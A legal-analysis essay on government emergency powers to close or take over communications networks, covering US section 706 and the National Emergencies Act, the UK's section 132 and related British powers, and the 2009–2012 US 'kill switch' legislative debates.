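### What the National Emergencies Act adds

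Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after discovering that emergencies proclaimed decades earlier still gave Presidents special powers. One was Truman's 1950 emergency, which Danaher had treated as a current concern in *Bendix*. The Act ended the powers from those old emergencies in September 1978 and set up a procedure for new emergencies.

A President who declares a national emergency must now send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The declaration activates only the emergency provisions that the President names, either in the declaration itself or in a later published order. A proclamation that did not name section 706(c) would therefore not allow anyone to close a radio station.

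The emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice in the last 90 days of that year that it will continue. The President can end it sooner, and so can Congress by joint resolution. The Act requires each house to consider every six months whether the emergency should end, although Congress has largely ignored this duty.

These rules make a closure more visible but do little to prevent one. The Act does not define "national emergency". A joint resolution to end an emergency needs the President's signature or, if he vetoes it, a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

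Presidents have also renewed some emergencies for many years. Barack Obama declared one in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, and his successors renewed it. The Act lets the President name further powers later, so a President might try to add section 706(c) to an existing emergency like this one. A company could object that (c) requires a proclamation, whereas Obama used an executive order to invoke an economic sanctions law. The President could respond by issuing a proclamation.

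It is less certain that the National Emergencies Act applies to wires. Subsection (c) lists war, threats of war, peril and disaster and then adds "or other national emergency", which implies that everything on the list is a national emergency. Subsection (d) does not use the phrase. The Act also treats a declaration of war by Congress and a national emergency as different events. A President could argue that a proclamation under (d) is a finding about war and so needs no annual renewal. A court might reject that argument, but if it accepted it, only (d) would limit how long a wire closure could last.

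### When the wire power ends

The President's power over wires lasts until six months after the state or threat of war ends. According to the Congressional Research Service, the war with Germany formally ended in October 1951 and the war with Japan in April 1952, years after both had surrendered. If Congress had not set an earlier end date, the section 706 power over wires could have lasted until October 1952.

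Courts leave it to Congress and the President to decide when a war is over. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government deport a German as an enemy alien on that ground, three years after the fighting stopped. A threat of war is even harder to date because no treaty marks its end. In practice, it could last as long as the President maintained that it existed.

Subsection (d) therefore lets the House and the Senate set an earlier end date for the power by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. The House committee stressed this advantage in 1941 and cited as a precedent the Lend-Lease Act, under which Roosevelt supplied arms to the Allies.

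That precedent was weaker than it looked, because Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act but privately thought its concurrent resolution clause was unconstitutional. He wrote a memorandum explaining why, and Robert Jackson, his former Attorney General, published the memorandum in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1953.

The Supreme Court came to much the same view in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration authorities had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former student. The House of Representatives used a statutory power to cancel the suspension by its own vote, without the Senate or the President. The justices ruled that when Congress changes people's legal rights, both houses must pass the measure and present it to the President. Two weeks later the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a decision against a legislative veto that required the votes of both houses but bypassed the President.

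After *Chadha*, a court would probably not enforce a concurrent resolution ending the President's power under subsection (d). A defender of the subsection could reply that the resolution would not change the law, because Congress gave the President a temporary power and the resolution would only set its expiry date. But the resolution would have the effect of a repeal, since Congress's vote would make a previously lawful closure unlawful. Congress switched the National Emergencies Act from concurrent to joint resolutions in 1985, evidently because it saw the same risk there, but it did not update section 706.

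Even without this check, the President's power would probably survive. Under 47 U.S.C. § 608, if a court strikes down one provision of the Communications Act, the rest remains in force. In *Chadha* the Supreme Court relied on a similar clause to keep the rest of the immigration law. A company could argue that Congress would never have given the President the wire power without a way to take it back, but section 608 makes that argument hard to win. If the power survived without the check, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to end a closure, probably over a veto.

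### What the President cannot change

Subsection (g) contains two limits that were not in the House committee's draft of December 1941. Congress added them before passing the law the following month.

One limit, in subsection (g), stops the President from amending FCC rules in a way that the FCC itself could not. If the FCC has no authority to regulate a type of business, the President cannot use an emergency to write rules for it. The limit applies only to amendments, not to closures or takeovers, so a company outside the FCC's ordinary rules could not rely on it to stay open. The company could still argue that it was not a radio station or a wire facility.

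The other limit, which applies only to wires, is that no action under (d) may remain in effect after the President's authority to take it has expired. An order closing a telephone exchange would lapse at that point, even if the President had written it to last indefinitely.

Subsection (f) protects state taxes and "lawful police regulations" from the President's orders, with exceptions for government messages and for the stocks and bonds of communications companies. Congress copied this from the 1918 resolution, even though White had read the same words narrowly in *Dakota Central*. A state could probably still apply its fire code to a building the federal government had taken over, but it could not use its police powers to reopen one the President had closed.

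### Payment for use, but not for silence

When a government department uses or controls a facility, subsection (e) requires the President to work out just compensation and ask Congress to appropriate the money. If the owner disputes the amount, the 75 per cent formula from 1918 applies, and claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims.

In 1951, Miller tried to extend compensation to closures. His draft would have paid owners for "loss resulting from such closing or control", but Congress did not adopt it. The government could argue from this that Congress considered paying for closures and decided against it.

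Two Supreme Court decisions about wartime mines suggest that the owner's remaining claim, under the Fifth Amendment's protection of private property, would be hard to win. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government took over a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Court made it pay for losses during that period. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to more useful work. The Court refused compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

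A company closed under section 706 would be in much the same position as the gold miners. If officials removed its equipment, which subsections (c) and (d) both allow, it could try to distinguish its case by arguing that the government had physically taken something. Closing a facility also costs the government less than taking it over, which gives it a reason to choose closure even when a takeover might serve the purpose just as well.

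### Penalties and who carries out an order

Until 1951 section 706 had no criminal penalty of its own for disobeying the President. FCC commissioner George Sterling pointed out the gap at the Senate hearings. The Defense Department asked for fines of up to $50,000 for companies and $10,000 for individuals, with up to five years in prison. Johnson thought this harsh and said compliance should be "a matter of patriotism".

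The FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* reprints the text Congress passed. Under subsection (h), a company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison or both. Both fines are a tenth of what the department had wanted. Anyone who disobeys in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces a fine of up to $20,000 and up to 20 years in prison.

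The ordinary fines can now exceed the amounts stated in (h). A general sentencing law, section 3571 of title 18, overrides low maximum fines in older statutes unless those statutes expressly opt out, and (h) does not. For an offence carrying a year in prison, it allows a company to be fined up to $200,000, or twice what the company gained or others lost. Even $200,000 is a minor expense for a national network or a leading AI company, so the risk of prison for an executive is probably the stronger threat.

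The President can delegate this work. Since Truman's delegation to the FCC, Presidents have moved the work between several offices. The current delegation is Executive Order 13618, which Obama issued in July 2012. It assigns the powers in subsections (a), (c), (d) and (e) to the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The notes in the 2024 printing of the US Code list no order replacing it. The Code of Federal Regulations still provides for a management structure, meant to survive an attack, to support the President's use of section 706.

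The Director can therefore decide which stations or facilities to close and work out what the government owes for those it uses. Obama's order leaves out subsection (b), so the decision to send troops to protect the lines stays with the President.

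## Section 132 and the British emergency powers around it, 1984 to the present

Section 706 grew out of a condition in radio licences, and the British power also grew out of licensing. The *Telecommunications Act 1984* ended the monopoly of British Telecom, the state telephone company, and prepared it for sale. Until 2003, companies needed a licence from a minister or from a new regulator, the Director General of Telecommunications. The government was giving up ownership of the network but kept a way to give orders to whoever ran it.

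### Secret directions under the 1984 Act

Section 94 of the Act let a Secretary of State direct any public telecommunications operator "to do, or not to do, a particular thing". Those words could cover switching off an exchange or cutting a cable. The minister had to consult the operator first, but needed only to think the direction "requisite or expedient" for national security or for relations with a foreign government. "Expedient" is a low standard, since a step can be useful without being necessary. The operator had to obey even if the direction conflicted with its other duties under the Act.

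Ministers could also keep a direction secret. They had to show Parliament a copy unless they thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. They could forbid the operator to reveal the direction on the same grounds. With the Treasury's approval, they could pay operators towards any losses.

The best-known use of section 94 was for surveillance. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *IPT Bulk Data Order for Reference to CJEU*, which sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice in 2017, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ had used section 94 directions to obtain communications data in bulk since 2001, and the Security Service, MI5, since 2005. The data could show who had contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they had said. The government did not admit to the practice until November 2015.

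The campaign group Privacy International had begun a legal challenge that year. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled in 2016 that the collection had breached the right to privacy while it was secret. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), it declared section 94 incompatible with EU law.

By then Parliament had replaced the section through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister can now give a telecommunications operator a "national security notice" requiring it to take whatever steps the minister specifies. The minister must consider the notice proportionate as well as necessary, and a senior judge acting as a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Parliament mainly intended these notices to help the intelligence agencies, although a minister might try to use one to have something disconnected.

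### From licence to entitlement

An EU directive of 2002 required member states to stop requiring individual licences for communications networks. Companies could enter the market under general rules, and a government could prevent one from operating only for reasons such as public security or public health. The Communications Act 2003 implemented the directive by replacing licences with an automatic entitlement to provide networks.

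This change explains the odd design of section 132. Under the old system, officials could write terms for revocation into a licence. After 2003 a fixed-line company had no licence to revoke, so Parliament needed another way to stop it in an emergency and let Ofcom suspend the entitlement itself. The grounds in section 132 closely follow the exceptions in the directive.

Parliament kept section 94 alongside the new power for 13 more years, but tightened its test from "requisite or expedient" to "necessary" and added a proportionality requirement. Ministers therefore had a secret power to make operators do almost anything and a separate power to suspend them.

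Radio is different because companies still need licences to use most frequencies. Ofcom has issued licences to mobile operators that it can revoke to comply with a ministerial direction under section 5 of the 2003 Act. Since ministers cannot use section 5 to suspend an entitlement to run a network, an operator that lost its frequencies this way could argue that the minister had done so indirectly. The government would answer that the right to use radio frequencies is legally separate from that entitlement.

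### How a direction works

Any Secretary of State can start the process under section 132, because "Secretary of State" in British law means any holder of that office. Press reports in 2011 named the Culture Secretary, whose department was then responsible for telecommunications, but a Home Secretary could use the power too.

Besides national security, the grounds in the *Communications Act 2003* cover "any threat to public safety or public health". The word "any" means the threat does not have to be grave, but the minister must reasonably believe the step is necessary, which is harder to show for a small threat. The threat does not have to come from the provider either, so a minister could suspend a blameless company because criminals, a foreign state or a piece of software was using its network to do harm.

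Section 132 does not require any wrongdoing, unlike Ofcom's ordinary power to punish a provider. According to the *Communications Act 2003 Explanatory Notes*, a suspension under section 100 requires serious and repeated breaches of the rules, a failed attempt to secure compliance by other means, and a proportionate response. Ofcom can act faster in urgent cases, but only against a provider that is breaking a rule.

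Ofcom cannot refuse the minister's direction, even if it thinks the threat is exaggerated. It has some control over the details of its own order to the provider, such as which equipment the order covers.

Ofcom's direction can suspend the provider's entitlement entirely or only for particular networks, services or facilities, or restrict it "in the respects set out in the direction". The direction must specify the networks, services and facilities concerned, so a minister could not just order "the internet" to close. In *Could the UK Government shut down the web?*, written for The Independent in 2011, Harding counted more than 3,000 internet providers in Britain, several mobile operators and at least ten undersea cables. Ofcom would have to notify a great many companies, or choose a few on which the others depended.

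It is less certain whether a restriction could force an internet provider to block one website or service. Danvers Baillieu, a technology lawyer quoted in Out-Law's *Social network shutdowns during times of disorder not justified, MPs say*, doubted in 2011 that the Act allowed it. The wording seems wide enough, because a provider that may carry all traffic except traffic to a named service has a restricted entitlement. However, when Parliament gave Ofcom a way to have harmful services blocked under the Online Safety Act 2023, it wrote a detailed procedure and required a court order. A provider could argue that ministers should not use a general phrase from 2003 to achieve the same result.

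A direction takes effect when Ofcom notifies the provider, unless it sets a later time. It lasts indefinitely unless it includes an end date, and neither Parliament nor a court has to renew it. The President's power over wires, by contrast, has at least a nominal time limit.

As soon as practicable after giving the direction, Ofcom must let the provider comment on its effects and propose "steps for remedying the situation". For example, a provider might offer to disconnect one dangerous customer so that everyone else could come back online. Ofcom can then change the direction's terms. The subsection about such changes refers to representations made "under subsection (3)", but the right to make them is in subsection (7). This looks like a drafting mistake, and it does no harm because Ofcom may also change the terms for any other reason.

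It appears that only the minister can decide to end a direction. Ofcom must revoke it if the minister says so, but the section gives Ofcom an express power only to modify a direction "without revoking it". A provider that had fixed the problem might persuade Ofcom to narrow the direction almost to nothing and still have to wait for the minister to lift it. The minister can also tell Ofcom how to carry out the revocation, for instance by restoring a network in stages.

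### Who pays

Ofcom can attach conditions to protect a provider's customers, and these may require compensation for losses and for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety".

Peter Gradwell, who ran an internet provider, thought that these payments would discourage ministers from using the power, and asked in Harding's article whether the government would want to "foot the bill" for switching off a multi-billion-pound industry. But the cost to the government is a weak restraint, because under the section the provider has to make the payments. The section contains nothing like the grants that ministers could make under section 94, and a suspended company that wanted money from the government would probably have to rely on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights.

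### Networks, services and associated facilities

In December 2020 ministers amended the definitions in section 32 of the *Communications Act 2003* to follow a new EU telecommunications code. Those definitions determine whom section 132 covers.

The definition of an electronic communications network covers the system that carries signals, its software, the equipment that switches or routes the signals, and the stored data that the provider uses to convey them. It also covers network elements that are "not active", which would include unpowered fibre. Signals include data of any kind and commands that control machines, so they do not have to carry a message between people.

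An electronic communications service must now be one of three types:

- an internet access service
- a service that connects people through ordinary telephone numbers
- any other service that consists mainly in conveying signals, such as transmission for broadcasters or between machines

The definition still excludes content services, and its emphasis on conveying signals also excludes many online businesses. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google's Gmail was not an electronic communications service, because it was mainly internet providers that carried the emails. A British court would probably start from the same reasoning.

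The definition of an associated facility is far looser than the other two because the facility only needs the potential to support a network or service and does not have to convey anything. The person who offers it does not have to own the network. Neither Parliament nor the courts have addressed whether the definition covers an AI company or its data centre.

### The penalty for carrying on

Ignoring a suspension or breaking a restriction is an offence under section 133, and the fine has no upper limit on conviction in the Crown Court. Directors who consented to the offence can also be guilty. Nobody can be imprisoned for it, whereas a person who wilfully disobeys the President under section 706 can go to prison.

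Gradwell said that if crowds were massing on the streets of London, many internet providers would be happy to disobey and contest the penalty in court. A large public company would be less likely to do so, because it depends on Ofcom's goodwill and could not easily explain to investors why it was committing a crime every day.

Breaking one of the customer-protection conditions has different consequences. Under *Powers to require suspension or restriction of a provider's entitlement*, the statutory text of both sections, the provider owes a duty to comply with the conditions to everyone whom a breach might affect. People who suffer loss can sue the provider, which must then show that it took all reasonable steps to comply. They can also sue anyone who deliberately induced the breach. Ofcom can also use its ordinary enforcement powers, including penalties of up to a tenth of the provider's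 relevant turnover.

Ofcom may also suspend the provider's rights under the electronic communications code, which allows operators to install and keep equipment on other people's land. But sections 132 and 133 do not authorise officials to enter a building and disconnect the equipment. If a provider ignored both the direction and the threat of a fine, the government would need a court order or some other power to disconnect it.

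### "Reasonable grounds" and the courts

Section 132 requires no war, proclamation or declared emergency, so a Secretary of State could give a direction in ordinary times without telling Parliament. In this respect it is easier to use than section 706, but the minister's decision is more open to challenge.

Section 132 requires reasonable grounds, so an honest but baseless belief is not enough, whereas under section 706 the President need only "deem" a closure necessary. British judges did not always give such words their natural meaning. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords considered a wartime regulation that let the Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origin or associations. The majority held that his honest belief was enough. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that the words required a cause that a court could examine. In the *Rossminster*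 case of 1979, Lord Diplock said that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong", and judges now follow Atkin.

A provider could therefore ask a court whether the minister had evidence that reasonably supported the belief that a suspension was necessary. It could also argue that the section did not cover its kind of provider, or that the minister's real purpose was something else, such as silencing critics. Because public authorities must comply with the Human Rights Act 1998, it could also argue that the order interfered disproportionately with property or free expression.

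On that last point, harm to bystanders would matter. In *Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, to reach a single site, which also cut off an unrelated academic's pages. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of free expression, partly because the Turkish court had not considered whether a narrower block would work. A British minister who shut down a whole network to stop one user should expect to be asked whether a narrower measure would have worked.

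Fairness is another possible ground. Section 132 provides for a hearing only afterwards, and the government would argue that this rules out an earlier one. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court considered an order that had shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial market. The bank had a statutory right to go to court after the order, but most of the justices held that the Treasury should have let it respond beforehand, since nothing made that impractical. A majority also found the order disproportionate. A minister could easily justify acting without a prior hearing during a fast-moving attack, but less easily after considering a suspension for weeks.

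The objective test gives a provider a real argument, but the minister still has advantages in court. Judges remain cautious about national security. In *Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords said that courts should give great weight to a minister's assessment of a threat, because ministers have access to expert advice and answer to the public. The government can also ask the High Court to consider secret evidence in the provider's absence, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the provider's interests.

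The nearest case so far involved section 5 and GSM gateways, devices that use SIM cards to pass calls from landlines straight to mobile networks at lower prices. According to the law firm Wiggin, the network receives only the number and location of the gateway's SIM card, not the caller's identity or, for a call from a mobile, the caller's location. In July 2017 Ofcom announced that it intended to let businesses run gateways for multiple customers without a licence. That September the Home Secretary directed it not to, on grounds of national security and public safety.

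VIP Communications, a gateway company, argued that the minister could not order Ofcom to ignore a duty that Parliament had given it. The High Court agreed and quashed the direction in April 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *VIP v SSHD* (2020), but the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the minister in *R (VIP Communications Ltd) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023). The justices decided only what section 5 meant and did not examine whether gateways were dangerous.

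That ruling favours ministers, since the justices refused to read an implied limit into a power to give directions for national security. But the lower courts had been willing to quash a security direction because they thought the minister had gone beyond the statute. The dispute took five and a half years, and VIP was in liquidation by the end. To survive a suspension under section 132, a company would need a judge to lift it temporarily within days, which is difficult when the government is warning of danger to the public.

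A provider may have a quicker route than the ordinary courts. The culture department (DCMS) told Harding that a provider could appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for business regulation. The department's *Tenth Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2021) partly supports this. It describes a general right of appeal against decisions by Ofcom and the Secretary of State under the Act, with the tribunal applying the same principles as judicial review. The tribunal would therefore examine whether the decision was lawful, rather than simply decide for itself whether the network should be running.

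### The record of use

No use of section 132 is publicly recorded. The best evidence comes from the reports that ministers must make to Parliament, under section 390 of the *Communications Act 2003*, on how they carried out their functions under the Act in each twelve-month period. Section 390 has no exception for national security.

The DCMS report covers the eight years to December 2020. It lists the gateway direction of 2017 and appointments to the board of Channel 4, but no direction under section 132. Four later reports by DSIT, the science and technology department that took over telecommunications, extend the record to December 2025 and list no section 132 direction either. They are the *Eleventh Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2023), *Twelfth report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2024), *Thirteenth report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2025) and *Fourteenth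 Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2026).

These reports are not perfectly reliable. Ministers published none between February 2014 and July 2021, and called the gap an oversight. The *Twelfth* report is meant to cover 2023, but its list of functions repeats entries from 2021 and 2022 and has none from 2023. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th July 2021* (2021) reproduces a ministerial statement claiming that the government had been "fully transparent" despite the gap, because it had followed the relevant parliamentary procedure each time it used a power. This offers little reassurance about section 132, which has no parliamentary procedure. Section 132 also does not require ministers to publish a direction, whereas section 5 does unless publication would harm national security or foreign relations.

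The bulk data directions also show that ministers can keep orders to telephone companies secret for 14 years. But GCHQ's data collection did not interrupt phone service. Customers would notice if Ofcom suspended a large network, so a secret use of section 132 is plausible only for a small provider or a minor restriction.

British authorities have used means other than section 132 to limit networks. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the City of London Police had the mobile operator O2 restrict its network around Aldgate station to emergency responders for several hours. The police relied on an existing scheme for giving responders priority.

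Ministers came closest to a public debate about the power after riots spread across English cities in August 2011. Some rioters had organised through BlackBerry Messenger, a phone messaging service, and the MP David Lammy called for it to be suspended. Prime Minister David Cameron suggested that the authorities might stop people from using social networks during disorder. Out-Law pointed out that section 132 already let ministers suspend communications providers.

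The idea lost support quickly. The Home Affairs Committee found that none of its witnesses recommended a shutdown, because the police had also used social media. Tim Godwin, former acting head of the Metropolitan Police, said turning it off would have been a "net negative". Lammy had changed his mind. The committee concluded that a shutdown would be "actively unhelpful". The Associated Press (2011) reported that Foreign Secretary William Hague said in November that criminals' use of digital networks did not justify states censoring their citizens.

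The culture department told Harding that only "a very serious threat", such as "a major cyber attack", would justify using the power. This was policy, so a later minister could take a different view without changing the law.

### Emergency regulations and orders about suppliers

Two other British laws could affect a network in an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws for almost any kind of crisis. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers tell network companies which suppliers to avoid. The table compares both with section 132 and the old section 94.

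| Power | Trigger | Target | What it can require | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 94 of the 1984 Act (repealed)** | Minister thinks it requisite or expedient (later, necessary) for national security or foreign relations | Telecommunications operators and the regulator | Almost any specified act | Bulk data collection from 2001 |
| **Section 132 of the 2003 Act** | Reasonable grounds for believing it necessary for public safety, public health or national security | Ofcom, then a provider of networks, services or associated facilities | Suspension or restriction | None publicly recorded |
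| **Part 2 of the 2004 Act** | An emergency that threatens serious damage, an urgent need for new rules, and inadequate existing law | Anyone the regulations cover | Almost anything Parliament could enact | None up to and during the covid-19 pandemic |
| **Vendor directions under the 2021 Act** | Minister considers it necessary for national security, and proportionate | Public communications providers | Limits on using a named supplier's goods or services | Huawei, October 2022 |

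Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act is the closest British equivalent to an American emergency proclamation. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of money or energy, or to transport or communications. The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay. The regulations must begin with a statement describing the emergency.

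Ministers can use the regulations to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, so they could close a data centre even if it did not meet the definitions in the 2003 Act. Parliament placed limits on this power that section 132 lacks. The regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. They cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

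Ministers must also be satisfied that existing law is inadequate. If section 132 clearly covered the target, they would ordinarily have to use it. But the 2004 Act lets them make regulations when they cannot find out, without a risk of serious delay, whether they can rely on an existing law. Doubt about whether section 132 applies could therefore justify emergency regulations. The government has been reluctant to make emergency regulations under the 2004 Act. In March 2020 it asked Parliament to pass the Coronavirus Act instead, and Parliament did so within a week.

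The 2021 Act came out of a dispute over Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. It lets a minister designate a supplier as a risk to national security and then direct communications providers to stop or limit their use of its products. DSIT records that on 13 October 2022 the minister designated Huawei and sent a direction to 35 providers. They had until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks.

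This is the one power in the table that ministers have openly used against the equipment inside British networks. They set a deadline years away so that customers would keep their service while companies replaced the equipment, so it was not an emergency measure. The 2021 Act also gave Ofcom stronger powers to enforce providers' general security duties. A UK Parliament document on the Bill mentions orders to take interim action in serious cases and penalties of up to 10 per cent of relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if a breach continues. Ministers sought further powers to issue national security directions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025.

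## The dispute over an internet kill switch, 2009 to 2016

On 1 April 2009, two years before the English riots, US Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009. Most of it dealt with technical standards, training and research, but one section would have let the President declare an emergency over a cyberattack and then restrict or cut off internet traffic on compromised networks. The section covered the networks of the federal government and of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. A separate clause would have let the President disconnect the same networks in the interest of national security. As Opderbeck points out in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012), the bill set no time limit on these powers and provided for no review by Congress or the courts.

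Critics called the proposal an internet "kill switch". In March 2010 the Senate Commerce Committee produced a milder version. The President could still declare an emergency, but the declaration would only activate response plans that officials had already published for comment. The President would also have to report to Congress within 48 hours. The committee specified that the section did not expand the President's existing authority, but left open how much authority the President already had.

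### The sponsors of the 2010 bill point to section 706

On 10 June 2010 Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced another bill, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the President declare a "national cyber emergency" if an attack on critical infrastructure was under way or imminent. The President would name the systems at risk, and their owners would have to carry out response plans. The director of a new federal cyber office could order further measures, and owners would have had to follow them at once unless they could show that an alternative would work.

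Critics called this a kill switch too, and the sponsors replied that the President already had one. In *Myth vs. Reality*, a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee fact sheet dated 23 June 2010, Lieberman and Collins wrote that section 706 gave the President "nearly unchecked authority" to close or take control of wire facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. They argued that their bill would make a President far less likely to use that authority. They added that the week before, the Department of Homeland Security had told the committee it considered section 706 one of the powers a President would rely on during a cyberattack.

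Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, agreed with them in Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010). He said the bill authorised only the kind of standard filtering that internet providers already did.

The sponsors had a reason to describe section 706 broadly, because a broad existing power made their own bill look modest. Lieberman was more careful before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 24 June. He said that the President could "arguably" take over or shut down much of the country's communications, and doubted that a kill switch was technically feasible. The department's testimony, even as the sponsors summarized it, is better evidence because it came from officials who would have to advise a President during an attack. It suggests that the executive branch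 thought section 706 could be used against the internet.

The fact sheet also listed limits that section 706 lacks. Emergency measures had to be the "least disruptive means feasible" and lasted 30 days at a time, and the government could not take over infrastructure. The bill covered only systems whose failure would cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or a prolonged evacuation.

Opderbeck thought these limits were weaker than they looked. For example, the government could not block traffic that merely passed through a protected system unless it decided that nothing else would work. No court could review the emergency declaration or the measures that followed. He also read the bill as letting the President renew the measures indefinitely, but the fact sheet said Congress would have to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

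The committee approved the bill unanimously, as Prince (2010) reported in *Controversial Cyber-Bill Passes Senate Homeland Security Committee*. The full Senate never voted on it, and it expired at the end of the year.

### All or nothing

In a report that December, which Opderbeck quotes, the committee said it understood section 706 to let the President take over wire communications and, if the President chose, "shut a network down". But it said it was "not clear that the President could order a lesser action". Its examples were blocking a "malicious signature", a recognisable pattern in harmful traffic, and ordering a company outside the communications sector, such as one running a power station, to protect its own computers.

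Lieberman compared his bill to a scalpel and section 706 to a sledgehammer. Suppose a foreign government released a program that spread through one internet provider's network and damaged the machines it reached. Engineers might be able to stop it by filtering out its traffic. If the committee was right, the President could not order the filter but could shut down the provider, cutting off every hospital and business that used it. The President might then do nothing out of caution, or far too much out of fear.

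The problem is less serious for communications companies than the committee feared. The President can close "any facility or station" for wire communication, and so can close a single exchange or cable landing station and leave the rest of the network running. The President can also let a government department take control of a facility, and that department could then install the filter itself. In *Dakota Central* the Supreme Court let Burleson use such control to set local rates, so a court would probably let the government use it to block traffic. For radio, Fahy's 1941 advice also supports an order to block particular messages.

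These milder options would still need a proclamation that a state or threat of war existed. A takeover would also require the government to pay the owner and officials to give technical instructions for a network they did not know.

The committee's doubt about companies outside communications is harder to answer. In 1941 the House committee wanted the wire power to reach lines owned by businesses that were not carriers, so the President could probably close a power company's private communications lines. But nothing in section 706 would let the President order that company to update its software or shut down an infected turbine. The same problem applies today to AI companies that run servers but no network of their own.

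The legal scholar Laura West goes further than the committee, arguing that existing powers are "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers and parts of the internet during a massive cyberattack, and that most scholars had been too quick to conclude that section 706 would be enough. The committee's two examples support her argument about isolating individual computers, but not about shutting down an internet provider, where the wording of the wire power is much stronger.

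### Congress tries to limit section 706 and gives up

Egypt's internet blackout in January 2011 made the sponsors' position harder to defend. The next month they introduced the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. In the Congressional Record (2011), one of them called the 1934 law "a crude sledgehammer built for another time and technology". The new bill stated that neither the President nor any other federal official had authority to "shut down the Internet", even under section 706.

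Opderbeck found this almost comical because the bill also included a finding that shutting down the internet was technically impossible. Congress would have been denying the President the power to do something that nobody could do. The bill also did not define "shut down the Internet", so a President who closed the five largest providers could have said that the internet was still running.

Under the bill, an emergency could last up to 120 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution to continue it. Owners of systems listed as critical could challenge the listing in federal court, but not the emergency itself.

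The sponsors replaced that bill in February 2012 with the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which gave the President no emergency power over the internet and left section 706 unchanged. Lieberman told the Senate that they had considered limiting the President's wartime powers under the 1934 Act. They dropped the idea because so many people had misunderstood or misrepresented it that it might have prevented the rest of the bill from passing. The Senate still did not pass the bill.

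The public campaign against a kill switch therefore helped to preserve section 706, an older and less restricted one. Opderbeck called the removal of the kill switch from Lieberman's bill "something of a ruse" because section 706 remained in force.

According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, the Obama administration declined to name any powers it was relying on other than the 1934 Act. In August 2011 the ACLU asked several agencies for their policies on shutting down the internet and the legal basis for them. It had received no substantive answer when it published its account.

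### Which powers depend on FCC rules

In a 2012 article, Opderbeck doubted that section 706 covers the internet. The radio power in subsection (c) lets the President suspend or amend the rules for stations and devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". Read literally, he wrote, those words would cover anything that runs on electricity. But because the clause is about suspending or amending existing rules, he thought it clearly meant broadcasting and other equipment that the federal government already regulated. He also cited a 2009 FCC report in which the agency was unsure how far its own authority over internet services went.

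This argument works for the part of subsection (c) that he quoted, but it does not rebut the Senate committee's position, which relied on the wire power in subsection (d). It also does not cover closures, which do not work by changing rules.

In his January 2013 article on the "hidden" kill switch, Opderbeck distinguished the provisions of section 706 that relate to existing FCC regulations from those that do not necessarily relate to them, and treated the wire power separately. His main concern was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the services and content on their networks. The FCC had begun to adopt net neutrality rules, and many people who feared a kill switch supported them. Opderbeck warned that the FCC's claim of authority to regulate the internet might also give the President a "vast executive power" over it in war or emergency.

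Section 706 lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules for wire facilities during a war. If the FCC has no authority over internet providers, there are few rules to suspend, and subsection (g) bars the President from making amendments that the FCC could not make. If the FCC can regulate providers, the President can suspend a rule against blocking websites and might be able to replace it with one that requires blocking.

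Opderbeck saw this as a danger to free speech, and it is one, because a President could use the power to censor a website. It would also give the President the "lesser action" that the Senate committee thought was missing, since an order to filter harmful traffic does less damage than closing a provider.

The priority power in subsection (a), which applies only to carriers, also depends on regulation, but the closure and takeover powers in (c) and (d) do not. The table shows the difference for broadband, assuming the President has met the conditions for using each power.

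| Power | If broadband is a telecommunications service | If broadband is an information service |
|---|---|---|
| **Priority for essential messages** | Covers broadband providers | Probably does not cover them |
| **Suspending or amending FCC rules** | Could lift a ban on blocking, and perhaps require blocking | Little to suspend, and little power to add rules |
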